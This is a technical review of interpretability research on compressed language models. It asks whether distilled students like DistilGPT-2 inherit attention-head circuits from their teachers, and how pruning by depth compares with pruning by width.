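DistilBERT, the first model in the same family, started with copies of BERT's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, according to *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021). The code in Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019) uses the same six layer numbers for BERT and for RoBERTa, a related model. DistilGPT-2 followed in October 2019. According to Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), a guide to the training code, the company had applied the same method to GPT-2, so DistilGPT-2 probably started from those six layers too.

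Copying a layer keeps its heads in order, so teacher head 9.1 would have become student head 4.1, because layer 9 is fifth on the list and numbering starts at zero. The table applies this rule to every teacher head that Haskins and Adams discuss in GPT-2, and to one MLP, and its last column is inferred.

| Teacher component | Function | Match in the student | Where copying would have put it |
|---|---|---|---|
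| Head 4.4 | Links numbers to earlier numbers | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Head 7.11 | Carries numbers to the final position | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Head 9.1 | Raises the next number; attends to the year in Greater-Than | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Head 4.11 | Previous-token | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Head 1.5 | Links numbers and repeated words | None | Nowhere |
| MLP 8 | Favors repeating the last number | None | Nowhere |
| Head 5.5 | Induction | 3.10 | Nowhere |
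| Head 9.9 | Name mover | 5.2, loosely | 4.9 |
| Head 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first four heads are exactly where copying would have put them, and the two components without a match were in layers that Hugging Face would have left out. The head numbers are the strongest evidence of copying, because if training had rebuilt these functions from scratch, a function from head 11 would have had no reason to reappear in another head 11. Seven teacher heads in the table have a match, and four of them share their match's head number. With 12 heads per layer, four or more would agree by chance about once in 700 tries, assuming that Haskins and Adams did not look at same-numbered heads first. The layers also fit the ones Hugging Face would have copied, since two of the four heads came from layers 7 and 9, which copying strictly every other layer, from 0 to 10, would have left out.

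Two of the other matches also make sense if the student inherited its heads. Student head 3.10 would have started as teacher head 7.10, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka list as an induction head. Student head 5.2 would have started as teacher head 11.2, which they list as a name mover and Wang and colleagues list as a backup. Haskins and Adams chose one representative teacher head for each function, so the student head they matched to teacher head 5.5 may descend from a different induction head. Copying does not explain why 0.1 resembles 0.5.

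Inheritance would also account for two findings that Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret as compression. The first is that the models are similar at proportional depths. The teacher layers listed for that comparison are the same six that the student would have inherited. The second is that the student's layer 1 heads attend to the previous token more than the teacher's layer 1 heads do, with an average weight of about 0.36 compared with 0.24. The researchers suggest that this kind of copying moved to an earlier stage in the student. But the student's layer 1 would have started as the teacher's layer 2, which contains a previous-token head.

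### Evidence against simple inheritance

BERT and DistilBERT offer a better test, because the copied layers are known. Haskins and Adams repeated part of their study on this pair. BERT's head 1.11 links repeated words, as GPT-2's head 1.5 does, and again they found no similar head in the student. They take this as a sign that different kinds of students tend to lose this function. But both heads were in layer 1, which the DistilBERT recipe leaves out, so both students may lack the function simply because that layer was not copied.

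However, the heads that Haskins and Adams did match in DistilBERT fit poorly with how its layers were copied. They paired BERT's 4.2 with 1.9 and its 4.0 with 0.0, although copying put those heads at 2.2 and 2.0. They also paired the MLP of layer 6, which Hugging Face did not copy, with the student's MLP in layer 2. Only the last MLP of each model matched as expected. Either training moved these functions, or the matches are unreliable. Haskins and Adams note that both BERT models do poorly on number sequences, with logit differences of 1.17 and 0.49, and that their heads are noisier and less specialized. This makes it harder to match heads by eye, but the result still weakens the case for inheritance in DistilGPT-2.

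A patching result on Greater-Than is also hard to interpret. Faumi and Sumanathilaka copied the activity of head 1.5 from normal prompts into runs with a corrupted year. This restored 56% of the lost probability in the teacher and 47% in the student, both measured against the same loss of 0.547. If the student inherited its layers, its head 1.5 came from teacher head 2.5, so there is no obvious reason for it to behave like the teacher's 1.5. The teacher's 1.5 is also the head for which Haskins and Adams found no counterpart. But the teacher's 1.5 and 0.1 together restored 116%, so their effects overlap. Without results for other early heads, it is unclear whether the similarity between teacher and student is meaningful.

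In any case, copying could only supply a starting point. The student's head 4.1 has a different output from the teacher's head 9.1, and the student's layer 4 MLP resembles the teacher's layer 10, which was not on the list, as closely as it does layer 9. The functions most likely survived because the student inherited the heads, which a week of training then adapted to a shorter model.

### Did DistilGPT-2 ever lack name movers?

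Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat the S-inhibition heads and name movers as absent from the student because the teacher has them in its upper layers. But if Hugging Face copied the six layers named above, the student started with half of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, including two of the three name movers, so missing heads may not fully explain its failure on IOI.

| Head type | Copied, with position in the student | Left out |
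|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2 → 1.2, 4.11 → 2.11 | None |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1 → 0.1, 0.10 → 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Induction | None | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3 → 3.3, 7.9 → 3.9 | 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6 → 4.6, 9.9 → 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 11.10 → 5.10 | 10.7 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 → 4.0, 9.7 → 4.7, 11.2 → 5.2, 11.9 → 5.9 | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |

Faumi and Sumanathilaka then looked for surviving parts of the circuit by patching seven student heads, which they chose using the teacher's numbers. They ran the student on prompts with unrelated names and copied in each head's activity from a normal prompt. The patches restored almost none of the student's normal behavior. Two supposed induction heads had a small effect, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the path from the previous-token heads to the induction heads had no detectable effect.

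But only two of the seven, 0.1 and 0.10, would descend from the teacher heads with the same numbers. The student's 4.11, tested as a previous-token head, would have come from the teacher's 9.11. The student's real previous-token head appears to be 2.11, which was not among the seven. Haskins and Adams found its attention map almost identical to that of the teacher's 4.11. The supposed induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, would have come from the teacher's last layer. The weak patching results are therefore little help in judging whether the early stages of the circuit survived.

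The paper's search for name movers did not depend on the teacher's layer numbers. It took the 20 student components with the largest direct contributions to the logit difference and found the closest match among them for each of the five teacher heads the paper counts as name movers. The last column gives the share of each teacher head's preference for the right name, measured by attention, that its match kept.

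| Teacher head | Closest student head | Correlation of maps | Preference for the right name kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.14 | 0% |
| 10.0 | 1.6 | 0.44 | −15% |
| 10.6 | 1.6 | 0.65 | −21% |
| 11.2 | 1.6 | 0.78 | Undefined |

The matches for 10.0 and 10.6 have moderately similar maps but attend slightly more to the wrong name than to the right one. Even the match with a correlation of 0.78 showed no sign of acting as a name mover. Both matched heads are in the student's first two layers, too early for any S-inhibition signal to have reached them.

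The search may have missed the best candidates. The largest contribution from any student layer was 0.017, compared with 2.74 for the teacher's layer 9, so ranking the student's components by contribution was close to arbitrary. Heads 4.6 and 4.9 could easily have fallen outside the top 20, and the best match's correlation of −0.15 suggests that they did. When the researchers compared heads at proportional depths, listing the teacher's layer 9 with the student's layer 4, the lowest cosine similarity for any pair was 0.61.

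The tiny contributions do show that no student head strongly favors the right name. They do not show that the name movers are gone. A head that attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both would raise both scores by the same amount and contribute nothing to the difference. (Some component must favor the repeated name, since the contributions have to add up to about −0.47, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka do not identify it.)

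### Collapse or partial survival?

Haskins and Adams describe the same circuit in milder terms, reporting in an appendix on IOI that the student appears to have copied several of the teacher's functions effectively. But the outcome was the same in both studies. Haskins and Adams measured a logit difference of −0.29 over 100 prompts, and their averages over 500 prompts imply about −0.54.

The two studies differ in what they count as survival. Haskins and Adams compared attention maps by eye, looking for similar structure. Of their four matches, the previous-token head is nearly unchanged, and the duplicate-token head has a similar but noisier map. The induction head keeps the broad pattern with much lower weights, and the match for the name mover gives far less attention to the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka required a name mover to attend more to the right name than to the wrong one,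 which is what the task needs. Haskins and Adams do not show that student head 5.2 would pass that test.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's phrase "complete mechanistic collapse" is accurate for the circuit as a whole but too strong for its parts. The previous-token function survived, induction survived in a weaker form at best, and nobody has tested the heads most likely to be name movers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also caution that their result doesn't rule out some other mechanism for the task.

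### Which missing heads could explain the failure?

The induction heads are the most obvious suspects, since copying would have left out all four on Wang and colleagues' list.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's longer list includes 7.2 and 7.10 as induction heads, which the student would have inherited as 3.2 and 3.10. These could not have passed information to the only S-inhibition heads it would have inherited, 3.3 and 3.9, because all four are in the same layer. In the teacher, 7.2 and 7.10 can pass information to the S-inhibition heads in layer 8, which the student did not inherit. Copying would therefore have broken the induction route, even though the student would have kept heads of both types.

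That leaves a shorter route, from the duplicate-token heads in layer 0 to the S-inhibition heads in layer 3 to the name movers in layer 4. All three steps fit into six layers and would have been present at the start, so the circuit may have failed because the S-inhibition signal became too weak. Half of the heads that write this signal were missing, and the remaining ones had lost half of their input. They would also have had to work with a residual stream without the output of four of the seven layers that preceded them in the full-size model.

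The size of DistilGPT-2's error fits a weak signal better than a reversed one. Without the signal, a name mover tends to favor "John" because that name appears twice. DistilGPT-2 prefers the wrong name by odds of about 1.6 to 1, compared with about 12 to 1 in the pruned model with an inverted circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka similarly mention that the student may favor names it has seen more often, but they did not test this.

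### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test part of this explanation on the existing models. Comparing the weights of DistilGPT-2 with those of GPT-2 should show which layers it started from, since a week of further training is unlikely to have erased the resemblance. They could then force student heads 4.6 and 4.9 to attend to a name, as Wang and colleagues did with the teacher's name movers, and see whether the name's score rises. If it does, the name movers still work and the fault lies earlier in the model. If it doesn't, the student has lost the copying function.

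To separate inheritance from remapping, researchers need to train new students that start from different layers. Li and colleagues have shown that this is practical. They trained one six-layer model from GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and another from layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, using half of a public copy of GPT-2's training data and no teacher. The models' perplexities on Wikipedia text were 45.19 and 46.91, compared with 45.26 for DistilGPT-2. Training the first model took 35 hours on eight GPUs. They wanted a way to compress GPT-2 with fewer resources and did not examine either model's circuits.

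The even layers happen to suit this question well because they include all four steps of the longest IOI route, in the right order: previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, induction head 6.9, S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, and name mover 10.0. They leave out 9.1, the head that both studies matched with 4.1, but keep three others that carry the year in Greater-Than: 6.9, 8.8 and 8.11. A student initialized from these layers and then distilled should therefore differ from DistilGPT-2 in specific ways if heads are inherited, but very little if their survival depends on depth.

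| Student's starting weights | Prediction if it inherits its heads | Prediction if depth decides |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9, 11 | Head 4.1 resembles 9.1; IOI fails | A head near layer 4 resembles 9.1; IOI fails |
| Layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Heads 3.9, 4.8 and 4.11 carry the year, and none closely resembles 9.1; IOI has a better chance | A head near layer 4 resembles 9.1; IOI fails |
| Random | Few close matches, and head numbers agree only by chance | A head near layer 4 resembles 9.1; IOI fails |

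All three students would need to be trained on the same data with the same distillation objectives, since DistilGPT-2 had a teacher and Li and colleagues' models did not. The randomly initialized student matters because it is the only one in which any function resembling the teacher's must have come from training. Each student would need to be trained several times to separate the effect of the starting layers from ordinary variation between runs.

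There is evidence that the choice of starting layers affects a student's performance. Li and colleagues found that six-layer models made from the top half of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 49.61 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, compared with 29.86 for the bottom half and 26.14 for layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of layers also had a significant effect when they distilled BERT for particular tasks. Neither result shows which head functions the students kept.

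In larger models, it is still unknown which individual heads keep their functions. Haskins and Adams also compared Llama 3.1 8B with an existing version made by removing 16 of its 32 layers and distilling the rest on 94 billion tokens. On sequences of digits, the smaller model had a slightly higher logit difference than its parent (4.87 compared with 4.18). Haskins and Adams did not match individual heads between the two because tracing full circuits in models of that size was too complex. The smaller model started with layers from its parent, so a natural next step would be to check whether same-numbered heads kept their functions.

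## Where do functions merge or move to another layer, and what does it cost?

DistilGPT-2 has half as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small, so it could keep all of its parent's functions only if some components each performed the functions of two parent components. Haskins and Adams report one such merger each in DistilGPT-2 and DistilBERT. Both arose during ordinary distillation, in which no developer combined two heads' maps. Both students also depend more heavily on single components for the task than their teachers do.

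### Two possible mergers

On number sequences, the MLP in the student's layer 4 resembles the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10. Haskins and Adams compared the main directions in which the MLPs' activity varies. The student's layer 4 had a cosine similarity of 0.634 with the teacher's layer 9, 0.687 with layer 10 and 0.360 with layer 8. They also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into next-token scores, as if the model ended there. The right answer emerged around layers 9 and 10 in the teacher and at layer 4 in the student.

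The similarity scores fit either a merger or the loss of a duplicate. Suppose, for simplicity, that each MLP's activity varies in only one direction. The student's direction is then about 51° from one of the teacher's directions and 47° from the other, so the teacher's two directions could be anything from 4° apart to perpendicular. The student has combined two different computations if those two directions are nearly perpendicular, but has only dropped a duplicate if they are nearly the same. Haskins and Adams think that both teacher MLPs compute the next number, which makes a dropped duplicate more likely.

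The student's layer 4 probably started as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, so it could resemble layer 9 without any merger. Its resemblance to layer 10 is stronger evidence of a merger, unless layers 9 and 10 were already alike. Researchers could check by comparing the teacher's two MLPs with each other, then ablating them separately and together.

There is less evidence for the merger in DistilBERT. BERT's head 4.2 attends from each number to all the earlier numbers. The matching head in DistilBERT, 1.9, attends only to the previous number, and its attention map also has diagonal stripes, which appear when every token attends to a token at the same distance. Haskins and Adams suggest that this head has a second function, adding local context to each token. They think this could be why removing it wipes out the student's performance, while removing BERT's 4.2 lowers the teacher's by only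 7%.

They inferred the second function from the attention map alone, and the test prompts allow a simpler explanation. Each number ends a short phrase of the same form, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." A head that always attended exactly one phrase length back would attend from each number to the previous one and also produce a diagonal stripe. Testing phrases of varying length would show whether the head has two functions or one. Even if it has two, it may have inherited one of them. Going by the layers Li and colleagues list for DistilBERT, head 1.9 started as BERT's 2.9, which may already have had the stripes.

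### How much the student depends on single heads

Haskins and Adams removed the three main attention heads for number sequences from each model, one at a time. The table gives the fall in logit difference as a percentage and, in brackets, in points. The points are calculated from the percentages and the intact scores, which are 6.11 for GPT-2 small and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2.

| Function of the removed head | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
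|---|---|---|
| Links each number to earlier ones (4.4 and 2.4) | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Carries the numbers to the final position (7.11 and 3.11) | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Raises the score of the next number (9.1 and 4.1) | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |

As a percentage of its starting score, the student depends roughly twice as much on each head as the teacher does. The gap is much smaller in points and almost disappears for the second head, so much of the percentage difference comes from the student's lower starting score. But that lower score also leaves the student a smaller margin. Without its last head in the table, each model still favors the right number, the teacher by odds of about 53 to 1 and the student by about 2 to 1.

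Haskins and Adams attribute the student's greater reliance to a lack of backup heads like those Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit. If a head that supplies 3 points is removed and a backup replaces 1 of them, the measured drop is 2. A student with the same head and no backup would lose all 3.

There is little direct evidence of backup heads for number sequences. When Haskins and Adams patched intact activity into runs on scrambled sequences, heads 4.4 and 4.10 stood out in the teacher's layer 4, and they call 4.10 a likely backup. Only head 2.4 stood out in the student's corresponding layer. The student probably inherited all of layer 4, with 4.10 becoming 2.10. If so, the backup disappeared during training, not because its layer was missing. But 4.10 may have been doing part of the task all along rather than serving as a backup, since patching it restored performance while 4.4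 was still in place. Removing both heads from the teacher at once would show how much of the gap they account for.

### Does the effect shrink in a larger model?

Haskins and Adams repeated the ablations on two pairs of models: BERT and DistilBERT, and Llama 3.1 8B and the version of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B that keeps 16 of the 8B model's 32 layers. They removed each head and MLP one at a time and averaged the resulting drops in performance on number sequences. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

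| Pair | Mean fall in the teacher | Mean fall in the student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.06% (1.71 to 4.66) | 12.24% (6.45 to 18.83) | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% (3.42 to 9.57) | 16.89% (10.75 to 23.55) | 2.7 |
| Llama and Minitron | 0.84% (0.59 to 1.16) | 2.20% (1.58 to 2.93) | 2.6 |

These averages exaggerate the change. Each teacher has twice as many components as its student, and most components hardly matter for the task. If compression removed only these, the mean would double. Dividing each student's total by its teacher's number of components corrects for this and halves the student's mean. The ratios then fall to 2.0, 1.3 and 1.3, and the confidence intervals overlap in all three pairs.

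In the BERT result, a percentage fall in DistilBERT's logit difference also means little, because the intact model already scored the wrong answer slightly higher than the right one on average. Its mean logit difference was −0.17 over the 384 number sequences used for these averages.

The gap between teacher and student is 1.4 percentage points for the Llama pair, much smaller than the 9.2 and 10.6 points for the other two pairs. But Llama 3.1 8B has 1,056 heads and MLPs, compared with 156 in GPT-2 small, so its average component matters less in any case. The ratio between teacher and student is about the same for the Llama pair as for the BERT pair. Three pairs with different architectures and training are too few to tell whether the effect shrinks as models get larger.

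The Llama pair offers the clearest evidence that a few components became more important. Only two components in the teacher, the first two MLPs, reduce performance by at least 20% when removed, compared with eight in the student, including three attention heads. Removing head 15.22 alone reduces the student's performance by 74%. A lower starting score cannot explain this difference, because the student scored higher than the teacher on this task. But the number of components that matter at all barely changed. By Haskins and Adams's percentages, 12 components in the student and 10 in the teacher reduce performance by more than 10% when removed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the counts were 10 and 7.

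Haskins and Adams suggest that because students rely more on single heads, they may also handle unfamiliar inputs worse. This is plausible, but ablation only measures the effect of removing a component. Testing the prediction would require giving both models unfamiliar inputs with all their heads in place.

### Moving heads on purpose

A compressed model could also keep a function by moving it to another layer. Druzhinin (2026), in *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility*, tested this directly in SegFormer-B5, an image model used here to label each pixel as person or background. One stage of the model has 40 layers and 200 attention heads. Druzhinin removed 80 heads and tried to run the remaining 120 at only 20 of the 40 layers. The MLPs stayed in place, so this is a milder change than removing whole layers.

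The accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to that class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes. The full model scored 0.9600, and the model with 120 heads scored 0.9595.

Before removing any heads, Druzhinin moved single heads to a neighboring layer, without retraining, and compared the result with deleting the same head. Moving was better in 181 of 390 cases, no more often than chance. But most of these heads hardly mattered. In the 42 cases where deleting the head lowered mIoU by at least 0.00005, moving it was better in 38.

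Whether a moved head works depends on how the model prepares its input. Each layer in SegFormer normalizes the residual stream, shrinks the image grid with a learned filter, and normalizes the result before computing keys and values. If P is this preparation and A is the head's own computation, the head's output is

output = A(P(x))

where x is the residual stream. A head that moves from layer 12 to layer 10 necessarily receives a different x, but it can either keep layer 12's preparation or use layer 10's. Druzhinin compared these options in a version that ran all 120 heads at just 10 layers:

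| Preparation of the input | Change in mIoU |
|---|---|
| Each head keeps its original preparation | 0 (0.9607) |
| Heads share the first normalization | −0.0019 |
| Heads share the second normalization | −0.0125 |
| Heads share the filter | −0.0206 |
| Heads use the new layer's entire preparation | −0.0227 |

The last change reduced performance over 40 times as much as removing 80 heads had. This illustrates Druzhinin's claim that a function can move only if its computational context is preserved. The head can still work with a somewhat different residual stream, but its weights work only with the preparation they were trained with.

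In a test on 24 heads, retraining only the moved head left accuracy an average of 0.00007 below its level before the move. Retraining the preceding MLP as well raised accuracy above that level for all 24, by an average of 0.00014. Some of this gain may come from the extra training, so for the main experiment Druzhinin gave the same kind of training to control models whose heads stayed in their original 40 layers.

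| Layers with attention | Control | After moving heads | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9604 | 0.9607 | +0.0003 (−0.0005 to +0.0010) |
| 14 | 0.9604 | 0.9602 | −0.0003 (−0.0023 to +0.0013) |
| 10 | 0.9604 | 0.9591 | −0.0013 (−0.0056 to +0.0024) |

Running the heads at 20 layers did not measurably reduce accuracy. Druzhinin concludes that going further does, but the intervals for those accuracy changes also include zero. Even after more engineering, the 20-layer version ran only 3% to 5% faster, because it still does the same amount of arithmetic.

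Accuracy on this task may not be sensitive enough to show that the moved heads kept their functions. Only 48 of the 120 heads moved, none by more than four layers. In the earlier pruning, going from 120 heads to 80 lowered mIoU by only 0.0011 without retraining, while the extra training raised the control's mIoU by 0.0009. A model without the 48 heads might have scored almost as well after the same training. Druzhinin also found that a moved head did not always do better than a newly initialized one.

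The result may carry over only partly to language models. GPT-2 has no such filter and only normalizes the input before attention. In SegFormer, normalization was the step that mattered least when heads shared it. Copying whole layers into a student also copies their normalization, so the heads that DistilGPT-2 probably inherited would have kept their original normalization but received a different residual stream.

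### Do copied heads keep their function?

If functions follow weights, copying a head should usually copy its function. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied roughly the reverse of removing layers. They trained a 4-layer language model and repeatedly duplicated its middle four layers until it had 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. Each copy started with its original's weights and then trained independently.

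Because they knew which layers each step had duplicated, they could trace any head in the final model back to its origin. The step from 8 to 12 layers, for example, arranges the old layers in this order:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

Layer 10 of the new model is therefore a copy of layer 6 of the old one, which was a copy of layer 2 in the original 4-layer model. Head numbers do not change, so head 10.9 comes from head 2.9.

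Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 heads with the highest induction scores in the final model. All 12 came from four of the original heads, and 10 came from two of those, 2.9 and 2.10, which already had high induction scores before the first duplication. Each original head has nine descendants in the final model, including itself, so these two account for 18 of the 576 heads, or 3%. If ancestry made no difference, we would expect fewer than one of the top 12 to come from them.

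Copying did not guarantee a high rank, since 8 of those 18 descendants fell outside the top 12. Induction scores dropped immediately after the early duplications and recovered with further training. As in SegFormer, the weights seem to carry much of the function but need further training to adapt to a new place in the model.

Kapl and colleagues also traced function-vector heads, which extract the task from solved examples in the prompt. These heads developed later than induction heads, and the top 12 came from eight ancestors. A function that forms after most of the copying is done is less likely to spread this way.

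These results make it more plausible that DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 inherited its function from the teacher's 9.1. But growth is an easier test of inheritance than compression, because a duplicated head still has all the earlier layers that supplied its original with information, while a head in DistilGPT-2 has lost some of them. Kapl and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so another run might show more or less inheritance.

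### Kept, merged, moved or lost

A function in a compressed model can have four outcomes, and each needs different evidence.

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence needed | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The head that inherited the parent's weights still performs the function | It attends to the same tokens, copies the same information, and has a similar effect when ablated or patched | A head with a similar map but a different output |
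| Moved | A head elsewhere in the model now performs the function | The same tests at the new position, plus weights or training checkpoints that show where the head came from | A function that training rebuilt from scratch |
| Merged | One component performs two functions that were separate in the parent | Patching can change each function without the other, and the parent's two components did different things | A duplicate that the student dropped |
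| Lost | No head or group of heads performs the function | A search of the whole model that includes groups of heads, and a failure on tasks that need the function | A function that is weaker or spread over several heads |

A high similarity score is not enough even to show that a function was kept. The last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT have a similarity of 0.928, the highest that Haskins and Adams report for any pair of MLPs. Yet ablating this MLP reduced the teacher's performance on number sequences by 77% and the student's by only 5%. The task therefore depends on this MLP much less in the student, whatever the MLP still computes.

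The loss of a function is the hardest outcome to establish. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart in DistilGPT-2 for the teacher's head 1.5, which links each number to the one before it. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the previous number from the information that single heads copy. The classifiers were right 18.2% of the time for head 1.5 and at best 16.9% of the time in the student, in layer 4. The function may have moved to a later layer. But accuracy in the teacher peaks again at 15.6% in layer 11, so the student may only have kept something that the teacher's upper layers already did. A classifier can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers would have to patch a different previous number into the student's layer 4 heads and see whether its answer changes.

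## Does cutting width change the internals less than cutting depth?

A function that takes several steps should be more likely to survive when a transformer becomes narrower than when it becomes shallower, because narrowing keeps the steps in order. This argument is sound but limited. Nearly all the evidence from real models concerns their outputs rather than their internals, and that evidence is mixed.

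### What each kind of cut removes

Each layer adds something to the residual stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the stream that enters layer l, and fₗ(xₗ) is what the layer's heads and MLP add to it. Removing the layer deletes all of fₗ(xₗ) and breaks any later step that depended on it. Narrowing every layer deletes part of every such term, but the remaining heads still run in the same order.

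In the text A B C A B, previous-token heads in layer 0 record at C that B came before it. An induction head in layer 1 uses this record to attend from the second B to C. Suppose layer 0 has two previous-token heads, each of which adds 2 to the induction head's attention score for C, and the other four tokens score 0.

| Removed from layer 0 | Score for C | Attention to C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.93 |
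| One previous-token head | 2 | 0.65 |
| The whole layer | 0 | 0.20 |

The induction head's weights are the same in all three rows. Removing the layer that contains the two previous-token heads always breaks induction, but narrowing that layer does as much damage only if it removes both heads.

The advantage of narrowing grows with the number of steps. Suppose someone removes 72 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, either by deleting six whole layers or by deleting six heads from every layer. Wang and colleagues' list of the heads behind the IOI task gives the chance that at least one head survives for each step:

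| Route | Six layers deleted | Six heads deleted per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token → induction | 58% | 72% |
| Previous-token → induction → S-inhibition → name mover | 27% | 60% |

Much of the gap comes from heads that have the same function and are in the same layer. Three of the four induction heads are in layer 5, so they can back each other up if single heads are removed, but not if the whole layer is. Choosing layers deliberately can improve on these odds, since GPT-2's even-numbered layers contain all four steps. A function can also fail when its heads survive. In a pruned GPT-2 with damaged input, intact name movers attended to the wrong name.

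Cutting depth can change less than cutting width when the measure is how closely the remaining heads' attention maps match the originals. Removing GPT-2's last six layers leaves every attention map in the first six unchanged until retraining begins. Narrowing every layer changes the input to every head after the first layer. Attention maps could therefore look better preserved on average in the shallower model even if it had lost more functions.

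A model can stop working after a cut even if its remaining heads are unchanged. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) discusses an earlier nested design that was trained to produce output at a few fixed depths. Cutting it at any other depth leaves the remaining heads unchanged but raises perplexity to between 100 and 100,000, because the output step was never trained on the residual stream at that depth.

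### Three comparisons of outputs

Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, pruned three models that answer questions about images and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. To cut depth, they removed the layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least. To cut width, they removed the heads and neurons that they estimated would affect the loss least. The table gives the share of its original average score that each pruned model kept without retraining, with the narrower version first and the shallower one second.

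| Removed | LLaVA, 7B | Mini-InternVL, 4B | Bunny, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90.9%, 72.2% | 94.7%, 90.5% | 90.9%, 88.8% |
| 30% | 79.9%, 69.2% | 73.7%, 57.4% | 75.6%, 69.0% |
| 45% | 32.4%, 34.4% | 40.5%, 34.2% | 47.4%, 46.0% |

Cutting width outperformed cutting depth in all three models, at both 15% and 30% removal. The gap was widest on three benchmarks where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing one. With 15% of Bunny removed, the narrower version scored a combined 93.4 on these benchmarks and the shallower version scored 64.0. However, the shallower version did better on several multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

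Huang and colleagues conclude that removing layers especially harms free-form writing and multi-step reasoning. However, 22 of those 29 points come from GQA, whose answers are usually a word or a short phrase. GQA does require reasoning about an image, so weaker multi-step reasoning may still explain the gap, but the gap is weak evidence about longer writing. The paper also cites a 12.91-point lead for the narrower model on AI2D, a test about diagrams, but its results table gives Bunny 55.73 and 52.73, a lead of only 3 points. The larger figure seems to use Bunny's score on a different test, SQA. For LLaVA, the lead on AI2D was about 13 points.

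Retraining reversed the order when up to 30% was removed, with the shallower models recovering better, but at 45% and above the narrower ones did as well or better. Huang and colleagues explain that removing a layer gives the next layer unfamiliar input, which training can correct, and takes away a processing step, which training cannot restore. This explanation fits the argument from the residual stream, but they inferred it from benchmark scores.

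Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, retrained all their pruned models before testing them. They used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length before answering. They tested the instruction-following version on classification and generation, and the reasoning version on reasoning. The table gives the average performance loss, first for depth pruning and then for width pruning.

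| Task type | 20% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10.2%, 13.1% | 24.9%, 30.6% |
| Generation | 22.9%, 22.3% | 55.6%, 41.8% |
| Reasoning | 43.6%, 50.2% | 85.4%, 77.7% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than width when pruning is heavy. But they averaged four methods of cutting depth and only two of cutting width, and the width advantage at 40% pruning comes entirely from SliceGPT, which narrows the residual stream by removing the directions in which it varies least. SliceGPT scored 45.6 on generation, compared with 38.4 for the best depth method and 27.0 for LLM-Pruner, which removes groups of weights such as heads and neurons. On reasoning, SliceGPT scored 11.3, the best depth method 8.5 and LLM-Pruner 4.7. The method of choosing what to remove therefore mattered at least as much as whether the cut was to width or depth, and removing heads and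 neurons had no clear advantage over removing layers.

The doctoral thesis *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) compared versions of Llama 2 7B and two Gemma 2 models that had either half the layers or half the MLP neurons. The preliminary loss curves showed no significant difference, and in some cases the shallower version seemed to do better.

Retraining explains part of the disagreement, since it removed the advantage of narrowing at 15% and 30% in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Unequal model sizes may explain more of it. Mozaffari notes that the narrower models kept their attention intact. For Llama 2, that leaves about 4.3 billion parameters outside the embeddings, compared with 3.2 billion in the shallower version. Equal losses would therefore mean that the shallower model did as well with a quarter fewer parameters. Without retraining, the shallower model did better in only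 one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, LLaVA at 45%, where it was also the larger model, with 4.0 billion parameters compared with 3.8 billion.

Two models with the same training loss could still differ on reasoning tasks. The loss averages over every token in a text, and many tokens are easy to predict without a long chain of steps.

### Several sizes in one set of weights

Nested models allow a closer comparison because every size uses weights from the same full-size model. In *Bilaterally Slimmable Transformer for Elastic and Efficient Visual Question Answering*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2022) trained models that answer questions about images and can run at several widths and depths. One of them, based on the existing MCAN model, has six layers that process the question and six that process the image, with eight heads per layer. At a quarter of the width, each layer keeps two heads.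 To reduce depth, the researchers dropped the middle layers first. They trained every size to match the answers of a fixed full-size teacher.

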